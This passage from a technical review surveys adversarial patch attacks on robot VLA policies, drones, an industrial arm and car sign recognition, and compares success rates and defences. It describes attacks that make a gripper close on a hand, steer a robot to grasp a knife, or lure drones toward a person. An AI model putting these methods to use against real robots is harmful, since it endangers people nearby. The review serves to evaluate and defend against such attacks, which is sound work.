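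Fu and colleagues tested four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, one for each LIBERO suite. The table gives average success rates over the four versions:

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | VLA-Hijack, LIBERO surrogate | VLA-Hijack, real-robot surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.5% | 68.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 79.0% | 82.2% |

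Both surrogates were versions of OpenVLA. The LIBERO surrogate, the version for the Spatial suite, is also one of the OpenVLA victims, so one result in that row is white-box. The attack transferred well to UniVLA but only weakly to CronusVLA, which uses several camera frames at once and outputs continuous movements. Changing the surrogate's training data from simulation to real robots made little difference.

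The victim's own weaknesses mattered at least as much as its similarity to the surrogate. With the LIBERO surrogate, the UniVLA version for the Object suite failed every rollout, while the version for the Goal suite failed only 25%. Fu and colleagues also computed a patch on the Goal version, which made that version fail 64% of rollouts and the Object version fail all of them.

Different groups can get opposite results when they test a rival attack. Fu and colleagues computed a UADA patch on OpenVLA with real-robot data, and the LIBERO versions of OpenVLA still succeeded in about 64% of rollouts, close to the 68% with random noise. Lu and colleagues list a task success rate of 0% for what appears to be the same attack, surrogate and victims. Implementation evidently matters a great deal, so one study's poor result for a rival method is weak evidence that the method transfers badly.

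### Transfer across tasks but not policies

π0 and π0.5 generate movements by flow matching. They start from random numbers and refine them in ten steps:

A ← A + v/10

A is the current draft of the movement sequence. The network computes the direction v from A, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. An error in an early step changes A, and therefore the input to every later step.

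Tae and Lee, who had full access to the policies, optimised a patch to change v as much as possible in the first step. The patch was 32 by 32 pixels and covered the gripper in the wrist camera's view, about 2% of the image. It made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. π0.5 was harder to attack, but a patch of 64 by 64 pixels made it fail 99.3% of its tasks, compared with 6.5% for a random patch of the same size.

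Targeting one step worked better than targeting several. A patch that targeted the first three steps together made π0 fail only 77.5% of its tasks, because the changes that most affected the first step partly conflicted with those that most affected later steps.

Tae and Lee also recorded how the robot failed in five rollouts with π0. With the patch, it closed its gripper within seven control steps, long before it could reach an object, compared with about 46 steps without the patch. The arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the target averaged 18.6 cm.

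The patches transferred almost perfectly to new tasks but weakly between the two policies. Patches that Tae and Lee computed on images from the Spatial suite broke at least 97% of tasks on the other three suites. The larger patch computed on π0 broke only 8.9% of tasks for π0.5, the next version of that policy, barely more than a random patch did. The larger patch computed on π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's tasks, but there was no random patch of that size for comparison.

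### A patch beneath the target object

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to a wider range of policies. The surrogate, FastWAM, is a world action model, a type of policy that uses predictions of how the scene will change. The victims include two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) changes the vectors in the last layer of the surrogate's action module, just before it outputs a movement. One version (RMS) maximises how far the vectors move relative to their original length, and another (cosine) maximises the angle they turn through. If the vectors double in length without turning, the RMS measure is 1 and the cosine measure is 0. If they turn by 60 degrees without changing length, the RMS measure is still 1, but the cosine measure is 0.5.

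The patch is a square with sides of 25 cm, lying on the table beneath an object the robot has to move. The simulator renders it in both camera views, so it changes with perspective and can disappear behind the arm. Liu and colleagues also recomputed the rival attacks on FastWAM and placed them in the same way. The table gives average success rates over 400 rollouts:

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | OAPA, RMS | OAPA, cosine |
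|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 40.75% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 81.0% | 56.0% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 45.0% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 55.25% | 49.25% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 49.0% | 34.75% | 24.25% | 26.0% |

The difference between the two OAPA versions could be due to chance for every policy. On FastWAM, the random patch accounts for more than half of the total drop under the RMS version. On the other four policies, it accounts for a quarter or less, so the optimised pattern causes most of the harm there.

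Optimisation made more difference on the victims than on the surrogate, FastWAM. The RMS patch lowered success by 27 points more than a random patch did on FastWAM, and by 38 to 52 points more on the victims. A patch that exploited FastWAM's particular weaknesses should have a larger effect on FastWAM. The pattern may instead have colours or edges that distract many policies more than random noise does. A patch optimised for an unrelated image classifier, placed beneath the same objects, would be a better control for this than a random patch.

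Position also had a large effect. Moving the RMS patch from beneath the target to the lower right of the table raised LaWAM's success rate from 42% to 91% and π0's from 24% to 77%. This may help explain why UPA-RFAS left π0 with a 49% success rate here but at least 83.5% in Lu and colleagues' own tests, where they chose positions that did not hide objects. The surrogates also differ, so position may not be the only reason.

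Liu and colleagues computed their patches only on the Long suite, and the patches transferred unevenly to other tasks. The RMS patch lowered Cosmos Policy's success rate on the Object suite from 100% to 8%. On the Spatial suite, the success rate was 82% with the RMS patch and 89% with a random patch, a difference that could be due to chance.

UniTexture, an attack that Dai and colleagues published in August 2026, also aims to transfer across tasks, but it does so by covering an object's surface with an optimised texture. According to Liu and colleagues, such attacks can steer a policy towards movements the attacker has chosen, but the texture depends on the shape of the object it covers. A flat patch avoids this dependence because it can lie beneath any object.

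Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle. They selected six tasks with two movable objects and moved the same patch from under the first object to under the second. Across the five policies, the robot completed 10 of 300 rollouts with the RMS patch and 7 of 300 with the cosine patch. In 87% and 90% of the failures, respectively, the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

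This shows that the patch still works beneath a different object, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can choose which object the robot fails on. The robot usually handles the second object later, so an ordinary failure is also more likely after the first object is in place. The test had no random patch for comparison, and it did not check whether the robot can still handle the second object successfully when the patch is beneath the first.

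### Shared encoders as an explanation

If transfer came mainly from shared encoders, an attacker could compute a patch on the public model the victim was built from. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. OpenVLA and UniVLA were both trained from Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model that contains SigLIP and DINOv2. Pang and colleagues optimised patches on Prismatic-7B to distort its image tokens and suppress its internal evidence of the objects, attributes and relations relevant to the instruction. The patches covered 5% of the image, at random positions.

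Without a patch, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of rollouts. A random patch lowered this to 49.0%, a plain grey square to 48.2% and the Prismatic patch to 33.2%. On UniVLA, success fell from 93.1% to 67.6% with a random patch and 46.0% with the Prismatic patch. OpenVLA and UniVLA thus inherit some weaknesses from Prismatic, but on both policies the random patch alone caused more than half of the drop seen with the Prismatic patch.

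Robot training seems to remove part of the inherited weakness. When Xu and colleagues computed their encoder attack, EDPA, on OpenVLA's own encoder, it reduced the policy's success rate to zero. When Pang and colleagues computed EDPA on Prismatic-7B instead, OpenVLA still succeeded in 46.2% of rollouts. The random patch positions may explain part of the difference, but the results suggest that the attack is much weaker when the attacker has only the public encoder.

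Other surrogates give mixed evidence on which shared parts matter. LLaVA-1.5 has the same Llama 2 language model as OpenVLA but a CLIP encoder, and its patch left OpenVLA with a success rate of 43.8%. With a patch from PaliGemma, which has a SigLIP encoder and a different language model, the rate was 48.7%, no better than random noise. So having encoders derived from SigLIP in both models was not enough for the patch to transfer. The shared language model cannot fully explain LLaVA's small advantage either, because a patch computed only on LLaVA's image tokens, without running the language model, did almost as well, at 44.6%.

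A patch computed on PaliGemma, the model π0.5 comes from, did little more harm to π0.5 than a random patch. The success rate was 93.6% with the PaliGemma patch and 94.6% with the random one. A UADA patch computed on OpenVLA lowered it to 82.9%, even though OpenVLA comes from a different ancestor.

Pang and colleagues offer two reasons for π0.5's resistance: its robot training changed many of PaliGemma's parameters, and its repeated refinement of movements smooths out errors. Tae and Lee's white-box results cast doubt on whether refinement protects policies in general, since a suitable patch made π0.5 fail nearly all of its tasks despite it. In a related experiment, they applied the patch in only one early step and gave the policy clean images in the remaining steps. The error first shrank, then grew about threefold.

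The table below groups the main results by how the surrogate relates to the victim. The figures are success rates, compared with those under a random patch unless noted otherwise.

| Relation | Surrogate and victim | Comparison | Optimised patch | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | π0 on itself | About 92% | Below 1% | Tae and Lee |
| Same model | FastWAM on itself | 62.3% | 35.3% | Liu and colleagues |
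| Fine-tuned relative | OpenVLA with real-robot data, on OpenVLA for LIBERO | 68.2% | 0.3% | Fu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned relative | OpenVLA on OpenVLA-OFT | 97–98% (no patch) | 6–62% | Lu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned relative | Prismatic-7B on OpenVLA | 49.0% | 33.2% | Pang and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned relative | PaliGemma on π0.5 | 94.6% | 93.6% | Pang and colleagues |
| Same encoder family | OpenVLA on UniVLA | 93.2% | 26.5% | Fu and colleagues |
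| Same encoder family | π0 on π0.5 | About 91% | About 89% | Tae and Lee |
| Different encoder | LLaVA-1.5 on OpenVLA | 49.0% | 43.8% | Pang and colleagues |
| Different encoder | OpenVLA on π0 | 92.0% (no patch) | 84–86% | Lu and colleagues |
| Different encoder for at least one victim | FastWAM on Cosmos Policy | 86.0% | 41.3% | Liu and colleagues |
| Different encoder for at least one victim | FastWAM on OpenVLA-OFT | 87.5% | 49.3% | Liu and colleagues |

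Patches tend to transfer better between closely related policies, but relatedness predicts the result poorly. Among fine-tuned relatives alone, success under attack ranges from almost zero to 94%. The FastWAM results also show that a patch can transfer without a shared encoder. FastWAM's patch did considerable harm to both Cosmos Policy, which is built from a video model, and OpenVLA-OFT, which uses SigLIP and DINOv2. FastWAM cannot have the same encoder as both.

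All the victims worked with the same simulated arm, tables and objects in LIBERO, and their developers had fine-tuned them on its demonstrations. Some of the apparent transfer between encoders may therefore come from similar training images, and transfer might be weaker between robots that work in different buildings.

Pang and colleagues expect that hiding which public model a policy comes from would make the policy considerably harder to attack. It would hinder their own method, which requires the right public model. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that hiding the model would protect a robot much less against an attacker who can put a large patch beneath the object it has to pick up.

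## Trials on real robots and commercial vehicles

Trials on real machines include the effects of printing, lighting and the robot's safety limits, which most simulated tests leave out. Real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, so most include only 10 to 50 attempts.

### A gripper that closed on a hand

The clearest case of a patch making a robot grip a person is in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers attacked a UR10e, an industrial arm designed to work beside people. An industrial company had developed the arm's vision system as a case study, in which the arm takes a card from a visitor's hand and puts it in a set place.

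The system starts when one camera detects a waving hand. A second camera, mounted on the gripper, sends images to the detector YOLOv3, which locates the centre of the card. The arm follows the centre as it moves. Once the centre has stayed still for two seconds, the arm stops and the gripper closes.

The detector had only one class, "card". The attack moved the detected location of the card to the fingers holding it. It did not change a hand's label, because the detector had no label for hands. Even before the attack, nothing in the vision system marked hands as something to avoid.

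Jia and colleagues (not the group that designed tracker hijacking) stuck the patch on the card itself. They optimised it on 50 photographs of people holding cards to lower the detector's scores for the card and raise them for the hand. They kept the target location fixed because one that jumped around would never have met the two-second rule. The attacker had the detector's parameters, knew how the software turned coordinates into commands, and could handle the cards, but could not alter any program.

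The gripper closed on the hand in five of the 20 attempts to make it do so, and it missed the card in all 20. Five successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 49%. In a digital test, the patch moved the location to the hand in 7 of 30 images, so printing does not seem to have weakened it much.

A second patch, which only had to move the location away from the card, succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. Jia and colleagues define success as hitting a hand, but these 18 appear to be all the attempts in which the gripper missed the card. They report that the gripper went to the wrong place in 95% of all 40 attempts, or 38. That includes all 20 attempts with the first patch, which leaves 18 for the second. The 90% success rate is therefore the rate of contact with a hand only if every misplaced grip landed on one.

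The trials did not include a control with an ordinary picture stuck on the card, which might also have made the gripper miss. The gripper sometimes missed even when the detector drew the correct box, perhaps because the predicted centre kept shifting and the commands arrived late.

The UR10e has 14 safety functions, including an emergency stop and limits on joint position, speed, power and force. These functions made it safe enough to run the trials with a person's hand in reach. But they do not check what is between the gripper's fingers, so the gripper can close on a person's finger while staying within every limit. The functions could therefore make an injury less severe, but preventing the contact would take a separate check, such as a safety-rated sensor.

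### From a carrot to a knife

YOLOv3 is an old detector, but a similar error can occur in GraspVLA, a recent VLA model for picking up objects. GraspVLA first predicts a box around the target object, then a position for the gripper, and finally the movements. Developers call such intermediate steps chain-of-thought reasoning. Engineers can inspect these steps, which OpenVLA lacks, but they are also a precise target for attackers.

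Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, first measured how much a robot's movements depend on the intermediate steps. In simulation, they gave GraspVLA an instruction for one object and intermediate steps for another. The arm completed the task in the intermediate steps in 94.2% of rollouts and never completed the instructed task. Two other policies followed the instruction and the intermediate steps about equally, so this dependence varies with the policy's design.

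They then optimised a patch to move the predicted box from the object the user asked for to one the attacker had chosen. In simulation, GraspVLA completed the attacker's task in 75.8% of rollouts with the patch and 0.3% with random noise. For the real trials, the instruction was "pick up carrot" and the attacker's target was a knife. The robot was a Franka Panda arm with two fixed cameras:

| Printed patch | Trials | Intermediate steps altered at least once | Attack completed |
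|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm square, nothing on top | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Tablecloth, 57 by 43 cm, objects on top | 50 | Not reported | 19 |
| Tablecloth with a smoother, more natural picture | 50 | Not reported | 17 |

The first row shows a difference between 13 and 5 because GraspVLA keeps predicting new boxes as the arm moves, so the patch has to keep working until the grasp. Huang and colleagues found that the patch often failed after large arm movements, when the camera images no longer resembled those used to optimise it. GraspVLA also starts each movement from random numbers, which makes the result harder to control. In other failures, the box landed on the patch, perhaps because the pattern had acquired some of the knife's texture.

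Covering part of the patch can also disable it. In simulation, covering 10% of the patch at its edge cut the attack's success rate on GraspVLA to 8.6%, and covering 10% in the middle cut it to zero. The real tablecloths still worked in more than a third of trials with objects on them, so a larger patch made for that setting can tolerate some covering. The two tablecloths differed by only two successes, which could easily be chance.

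The real trials had no control patch. Clutter probably doesn't explain why the arm picked up one particular wrong object, and random noise almost never caused this in simulation. But counting how often the arm picks up the knife with an ordinary tablecloth would show how many of the 36 successes the pattern caused.

The attacker also needed GraspVLA's parameters, the camera's position relative to the table, and a photograph of a printed colour chart to predict how the ink would look. Huang and colleagues describe the danger of a robot handing someone a knife, but their trials measured only whether it picked the knife up.

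### The textured ball outside the simulator

After their textured ball had lowered average success by 31.2 to 39.9 points in simulation, Yang and colleagues made a real one of the same size, with a 3D-printed core and the optimised texture on its surface, and placed it in front of an Aloha robot with two arms. They tried five of the 13 tasks. The simulated figures below are averages for the same five tasks in the simulator's easy mode:

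| Policy | Setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Fall in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Simulated | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT | Real | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| π0 | Simulated | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| π0 | Real | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

Yang and colleagues report that 81.4% of the effect carried over to the real robot for RDT and 82.2% for π0. They calculate these figures by dividing the percentage-point drop in success rate on the real robot by the drop in simulation. Even without the ball, the real robot succeeded less often than the simulated one, so its success rate had less room to fall. Relative to the success rate without the ball, the drop was slightly larger on the real robot than in simulation.

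The study does not give the number of real trials, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The results are also surprisingly uniform, with between 79 and 84% of the effect carrying over for each of the ten combinations of policy and task. Even if each task had 100 trials with the ball and 100 without it, chance alone would typically shift each figure by 13 points or more. The raw counts would help explain why the figures agree so closely.

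If the counts are sound, the trials are good evidence that this ball disrupts a real robot. But Yang and colleagues report no trials with a plain ball, so the results do not show how much of the disruption comes from the ball's optimised surface.

### Drones that follow a person

Some camera drones follow a chosen person. A tracking program draws a box around the person in each image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this rule with a printed umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the tracking program draws a smaller box around part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved farther away.

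An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the drone should stop at

final distance = starting distance × (height of the false box / height of the correct box)

If the false box is half as tall as the correct one, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 6. The false box would have to be 1/24 of the correct height to bring the drone within half a metre. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of pattern, with shapes nested inside one another. As the drone approaches, the camera picks up finer detail and the program switches to a smaller shape, so the drone keeps moving closer.

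The researchers tested both the nested and the simpler patterns with full access to the tracking programs, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, a person carried the drone forward instead of flying it, stopping when the false box reached the original size. Only the nested patterns brought the drone within half a metre, and they did so every time. The 100% success rates for a limit of 9 metres, the range of a net gun, are less impressive because some trials started closer than that.

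The most important trials used three drones on sale to the public, whose software the researchers could not inspect. Each made ten real flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 |

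Xie and colleagues count any approach to within half a metre as a crash, because the person can hit the drone with the umbrella at that distance. They also observed real collisions with the two lighter drones, which flew at fairly high speed toward a person they had registered as distant. The researchers suspect these two models lack a check that the DJI Mini 4 Pro uses to verify its target. In one flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro's display showed the tracking box shrinking onto the pattern as the drone moved forward at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s. The researchers informed the manufacturers before publishing.

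Only one umbrella worked on these drones. Its pattern, which was of the simpler kind, resembled a standing person and was computed on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracking program. Umbrellas with patterns computed on convolutional programs failed, so an open umbrella with a strange pattern is evidently not enough.

However, the attack may depend less on optimisation than it appears to. In the digital tests, umbrellas with an ordinary photograph of a person scored 46.3% against MixFormer, while the optimised human-like pattern scored 42.0%. The score averages success over many thresholds for box size and confidence. Xie and colleagues report no flights with a photograph on the umbrella. If a photograph worked as well as the pattern in flight, the drones' weakness would be that they follow any picture of a person, and an attacker wouldn't need a surrogate or any computation.

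*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes an earlier trial with a small drone that follows people and a second drone that carried a patch to lure it onto a chosen path. The first drone was on average 0.57 metres from that path when only a person was present, and 0.34 metres from it when the patch was present too. The patch drew the first drone away from the person but controlled it only loosely, partly because air resistance on the patch kept the second drone from flying fast.

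Both studies concern drones that follow people, and their results are weak evidence about drones that avoid them. A drone with a separate obstacle-avoidance system might stop short of the umbrella whatever the size of the box. Xie and colleagues mention an earlier attack on the pairs of cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles, but it requires a projector within about 6 metres.

### Road signs and cars on sale

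*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed, altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a production car's commercial system in real driving. The attack did not require access to the system's software. Few later studies tested any car on the market, and those that did used only one model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from leading US brands, which they do not name. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with patches from three earlier studies, chosen because they had already worked in physical tests on detectors they were not designed for. They first checked their own versions of the patches on the original detectors,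 where two closely matched the published success rates and one exceeded its published rate.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car. The patch worked every time in two of them and had no effect in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. For one of the two successful combinations, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. Academic success rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular car is vulnerable, since they can overstate or understate the risk.

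Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a design they found to be common in these cars. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it, whereas the trackers in the earlier stop-sign simulations deleted a sign after a few seconds without a detection. With the longer memory, a patch fails if the system detects the sign even once.

If a sign appears in 20 such images and the outcomes are independent, a patch that hides it in 90% of images has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it in all 20. The memory makes faking a sign easier. A poster that produces a false detection in only 10% of images has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one in 20. Wang and colleagues prove that under this design, hiding a sign is never easier than faking one. When they recalculated earlier results with the memory included, the success rates of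 some hiding attacks fell from about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

A mobile robot can't fully apply this defence to detecting people. A car can safely remember a sign because the sign stays where it is, but a person may walk away. If a robot kept every detected person in its map until it had passed them, it would soon be steering around places that people had already left.

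The tests could understate or overstate the risk. They used patches dating from 2018 to 2022 and left out the SysAdv patches, which caused most of the violations in the stop-sign simulations, because nobody had shown that those patches transfer. A newer attack might do better. However, the tests counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign to its driver, and a driver who sees the stop sign can still brake.

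The most recent physical test of this kind used a much smaller vehicle. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put patches on a stop sign in front of a QCar, a research vehicle that runs a small YOLOv5 detector on board. They trained the detector on images matched to the car's own camera and computed the patches on a larger version of it. They also tested plain white and black squares. The table shows how much the largest patches changed the detector's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

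| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Three optimised patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.00 to −0.01 |

At 30 centimetres, a plain square of the same size had at least two-thirds of the average effect of the optimised patches. At 60 centimetres, the black square had a larger effect than any optimised patch. The pattern mattered more for small patches. The smallest optimised patches lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 at 30 centimetres, while white and black squares of that size did not lower it.

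The QCar and the sign stood still for 15 seconds in each test, so the results do not show whether the car would have stopped. D'Urso and colleagues plan to let the detections trigger the brakes in later work. The patch's effect weakened rapidly with distance, which suggests that a moving car would usually detect the sign before getting close enough for the patch to interfere.

### Small trials and incident records

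These trials show that the attacks are possible, but most are too small to give a reliable success rate. If an ordinary picture on the card made the UR10e grip a hand in 10% of attempts and an optimised patch did so in 25%, researchers would need about 100 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Failures in small trials are just as inconclusive, including the ten flights in which the DJI Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre.

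Researchers usually choose the patch's position, the lighting and the robot's task, and they may adjust all three until the attack works. An attacker in a warehouse has less control over these conditions, but can leave the patch in place for weeks and needs to succeed only once.

Records of real incidents would avoid this problem, because they come from robots in ordinary use. To identify a patch attack, however, investigators would need the camera images from just before the failure. They could run the robot's software on those images as recorded, then again with the pattern replaced by a plain surface of the same size. If the error occurred in the first run but not the second, the pattern probably caused it. Investigators would still have to establish that someone had put it there on purpose.

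Most robot failures are unlikely to receive such an investigation. A dropped object or a sudden stop looks like an ordinary fault, the operator may not keep the images, and the attacker can remove the patch. A database with no recorded patch attacks would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tried one. Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts a year, a quarter of them succeed, and investigators recognise one success in ten. Patches would then cause an average of five failures a year, but only 0.5 would be recorded, and the chance of a year with no recorded attacks would be about 60%.

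An empty record also doesn't show whether robots resist patches or nobody has attacked them. Answering that requires knowing how many attempts were made. The tests by Wang and colleagues come closest to providing this number for cars, because they count failed attempts as well as successful ones. An operator could do the same with its own robots by placing optimised and plain patches along their normal routes and recording every encounter.

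## Tests of defences

A defence can retrain the vision software, erase the patch from the image, prove a limit on what a patch can do, or add sensors that a patch does not affect. Many published defences come from work on images alone, and Wang and colleagues' survey of navigation lists several that were not designed for robots. Four questions help to judge a defence's value on a robot: how much it reduces performance when no patch is in view, whether the testers tried an adaptive attack (one recomputed with full knowledge of the defence), whether a robot acted on the defended system's output, and whether anyone measured harm to people or only task success.

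### Fine-tuning the encoder

Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's encoder to resist their own attack, EDPA. The new encoder E starts as a copy of the original, E₀, and training minimises

α·‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + (1 − α)·‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

where x is a clean image, x′ is the same image with a patch, and α is 0.5. The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were, so the rest of the policy can use the new encoder without retraining. The second pulls the features of the patched image towards those of the clean one. Squaring gives the larger error more weight. If the clean features are off by 0.2 and the patched ones by 1.0, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.5, so training works almost entirely on the patched image until the errors are closer in size.

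The program improves the patch by one step per encoder update and restarts the patch from random noise every 1,000 updates, so the encoder trains on many half-finished patches instead of a single finished one. Xu and colleagues point out that this method has a weakness, because a patch sometimes covers an object the robot needs and the second term then trains the encoder to output features for the hidden object.

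The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in LIBERO, averaged over the four suites. UPA and UADA are the two older attacks from 2024.

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the harm from random patches but only about half of the harm from EDPA. On the Long suite, OpenVLA still failed 91% of rollouts with the EDPA patch. Without a patch, fine-tuning increased failures by about 1.5 points on average, but the effect varied by suite. Failures rose by 4 to 5 points on Spatial and Object and fell by 4 points on Goal.

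Xu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the EDPA patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who recomputed them could do more damage than the table shows.

### Recomputing the patch

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, attacked a defended OpenVLA-OFT policy first with patches computed on the undefended policy, then with patches recomputed against the defended encoder. They optimised both sets for 50,000 steps and gave each camera its own patch.

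They also tested whether a policy can borrow a defence from other tasks. They fine-tuned the encoders for the Spatial and Object suites, subtracted the original parameters from the new ones, and added the resulting changes to the encoders for Goal and Long. The two sets of changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so their plain average was shorter than either one typically was, at 7.8 instead of 10.6. Zhang and colleagues stretched the average back to 10.6 before adding it. The table gives success rates over 500 rollouts:

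| Suite | Defence | No patch | Old patches | Recomputed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | Fine-tuned on Goal | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal | Borrowed from other suites | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long | None | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long | Fine-tuned on Long | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long | Borrowed from other suites | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

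On the Long suite, recomputing the patch halved the fine-tuned policy's success rate. Testing with only the old patches would have made the defence look almost complete.

The borrowed defence did about as well as the one trained on the task itself, and the difference under recomputed patches on Long could be due to chance. Stretching the average helped, since the plain average gave only 76.6% success on Goal and 62.0% on Long under the old patches. Adding the two sets of changes in full gave 74.2% and 54.4%, and also reduced success without a patch by 11 to 16 points. The tasks were new only to the defence, because developers had already trained each target policy on its own suite. All the suites also use the same simulated arm, so the result is weak evidence that a defence would work on a different robot.

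The two groups' results for OpenVLA disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that the defended policy failed 40% of rollouts on Goal and 72% on Long when attacked with old patches, while Xu and colleagues had reported 74% and 91%. The gap could be due to recomputed patches in the earlier study or to differences in training.

### Correcting attention

Much the same group had already broken this defence with a different attack. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch, called AGSD, mainly to attract attention from the tokens that determine the robot's movement. OpenVLA failed 96.6% of rollouts with this patch, despite Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning. The study's averages for older attacks on that defence are identical to those Xu and colleagues had published, so they are not an independent check.

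Their own defence, SARF, also changes only the encoder, but it trains the policy to stay close to an undisturbed copy in three respects: the direction of each image token, the attention from the movement tokens to the image, and the similarities between tokens in regions relevant to the instruction. The AGSD patch, recomputed against the SARF encoder, made OpenVLA fail 28.6% of rollouts on average, compared with 23.5% with no patch. SARF raised the failure rate without a patch by 0.3 points.

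These are the best published figures for a defended OpenVLA, but the recomputed patch used the same AGSD objective as before. Most of that objective's weight is on attention, which SARF trains the encoder to protect. An attacker who knew this would probably drop the attention objective and target the robot's movements directly, as UADA does. The study tested SARF against UADA but describes recomputing the patch only for AGSD. Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by other groups as future work.

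The choice of attack also affects conclusions about the mechanism. Without the attention objective, the SARF policy failed 87.5% of Spatial rollouts under AGSD, compared with 17.0% for the full defence. Lu and colleagues found that an attention objective barely improved their patch for OpenVLA-OFT. The two findings are compatible because correcting attention should matter most against a patch that attacks attention.

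A transferred defence has the same limits as the original. When Zhang and colleagues transferred changes from Xu and colleagues' method, OpenVLA succeeded in 59% of Goal rollouts under the EDPA patch but only 2% under the AGSD patch. With changes from SARF, it succeeded in 72% under either patch.

Both studies also ran 100 trials per task and condition on a real PiPER arm. In the SARF study, a printed AGSD patch lowered average success on three tasks from 72.0% to 23.0%. Xu and colleagues' defence raised it to 40.7%, and SARF raised it to 65.0%. In the transfer study, a printed EDPA patch lowered the success of π0 on four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the borrowed defence raised it to 45.8%. With this many trials, chance cannot explain the gains. But neither study reports success rates for a random printed patch or for the defended robot with no patch in view, and neither describes recomputing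 the printed patch against the defence. All the tasks involved objects, with no people in reach.

### Training detectors on patches and noise

The strongest results for detectors come from *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues), presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. During training, the program gives each object in a photograph a 50% chance of carrying a patch at a random position. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where a change in colour would raise the detector's error most. It then adds faint noise to the whole picture, of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. The program reuses calculations from ordinary training, so it needs only about as much computation as training a normal detector.

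They tested the detector Faster R-CNN on people, using attacks recomputed against each defence. AdvPatch is the square patch from 2019, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothes with a pattern. The table gives average precision:

| Training or defence | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi (erases the patch) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
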